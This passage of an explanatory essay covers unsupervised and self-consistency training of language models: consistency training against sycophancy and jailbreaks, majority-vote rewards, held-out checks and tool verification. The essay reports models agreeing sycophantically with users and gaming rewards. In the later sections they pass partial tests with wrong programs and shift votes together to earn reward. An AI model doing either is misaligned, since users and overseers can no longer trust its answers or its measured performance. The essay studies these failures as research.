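They tested a stand-in for internal coherence maximisation that takes less compute and had produced labels of similar accuracy in previous work. In the stand-in, the model repeatedly relabels claims, using its own earlier labels as examples. It also sorted political statements by leaning when asked about truth. It did better on comments from news sites, where it was the only method whose labels didn't shift towards toxicity when asked about sexual content. The full method, which they did not test, might do better still, but a company using it on questions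 whose answers nobody can check would have no sign that the method had found the wrong concept.

### Training a model to ignore the user's opinion

Developers can use similar training against sycophancy by taking the model's own answer to a plain question and training it to give that answer when the user adds an opinion. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) presents this as a way to make models ignore irrelevant cues, including the wording of jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safety training. In the paper's experiments, training on the model's written answers protected better against jailbreaks than training on its internal activity, but training on internal activity hardly changed how often the model refused harmless requests.

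If the training works, agreement becomes stronger evidence. In the homeowner's case, the model's agreement had a likelihood ratio of about 1.6 when she stated her view, while the same answer had a ratio of 8 when she didn't. A model that completely ignores her opinion gives the same answer whether or not she states it, so its agreement will also have a ratio of 8.

The training can improve the answers she gets after stating a view, but not the ones she would have got by asking neutrally. It teaches the model to give its plain answers more consistently, including the mistaken ones. If the plain answer had been "nothing" in 80% of true cases and 60% of false ones, her agreement with the trained model would have a likelihood ratio of only 1.3.

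Some of her other checks become less useful. If she asks a question neutrally and then again with her opinion included, she now gets the same answer twice, which counts as only one piece of evidence. Claiming the opposite view no longer exposes uncertain answers, because the model keeps its answer even when it is uncertain. She could easily mistake this consistency for additional evidence that the answer is correct.

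Training could also teach the model to ignore too much of what users say. The model should give "the drawings show a beam above it" far more weight than "I think it isn't load-bearing", but users often say both in one sentence. Developers would need to include training examples in which the user supplies real evidence and the model should change its answer.

### What to keep out of the training

Whether training on these signals helps depends first on the model's starting answers. If training only strengthened the majority answer to each question, a model's accuracy would end up equal to that of its original majority vote. Of the models discussed earlier, PaLM-540B would have gained about 18 points on grade-school problems and GPT-5 would have gained nothing on the law-school exam. GPT-OSS-20B, if its scores are right, would have lost more than 20 points on everyday scenarios.

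Learning can carry over between questions, so this isn't a strict limit. In one experiment by Zuo and colleagues, a small model ended more than 20 points above its original majority vote. But its accuracy improved less on harder problems, rising by 45 points on the easiest of the five MATH-500 difficulty levels and by 17 on the hardest.

Shafayat and colleagues selected suitable questions without an answer key by keeping the third of the DAPO problems on which the model's votes agreed most. Training on these delayed the collapse considerably. Using labels from the original model, fixed before training began, also kept training stable, because the model could no longer earn rewards by changing its answers in unison. But neither method would remove an error that the model makes consistently. A misconception that wins 95% of the votes would easily pass the selection, and fixed labels would preserve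 it.

The company needs a check that the training doesn't reward, so that it can notice when training has stopped helping. Shafayat and colleagues held back 1% of the DAPO problems, about 170, and used their known answers to decide when to stop training. The stopping point they chose was also close to the best one for the other test sets. With 170 problems and an accuracy of about 30%, the margin of error is around seven percentage points, which is small enough to detect a collapse but too large to detect a slow decline. The company should also keep some problems for a single final test, because choosing the best of many training runs by their scores on the same 170 problems would gradually optimize for those problems too.

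Training a probe on easier questions with known answers can help, though less dependably. Canavan and colleagues trained a probe on labelled number comparisons, then used it to separate malicious computer commands from safe ones. In the larger Llama model, it reached an AUROC of 0.87. No method that learned from unlabelled commands exceeded 0.75 when at least 99% of the commands were safe. In the smaller model, the same kind of probe reached only 0.67.

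Some tasks can be checked without relying on the model's opinion. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses outside tools to correct votes in which a popular wrong answer would otherwise be rewarded and become more common each round. He and colleagues expect such checks to scale better than votes, because a mathematical proof checker doesn't get worse as the model improves. That holds for a complete proof, but if a check covers only part of a task, a model can still learn to pass it without solving the task. Wen and colleagues rewarded programs for passing two easy tests, and those programs often passed the evaluators' own tests too, despite being wrong.

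No such tool exists for a question about what a promise requires. The company could train the model on one kind of consistency and test it on another, for instance by rewarding stable answers and then checking whether the answers to related questions contradict each other. This would expose a model that had learned to say "yes" to everything, but not one that had learned a consistent mistake.

The homeowner probably doesn't know which signals the company rewarded when it trained her model. If she has measured how often the model's stable answers were right, she should measure it again, on questions with known answers, whenever the company replaces the model.
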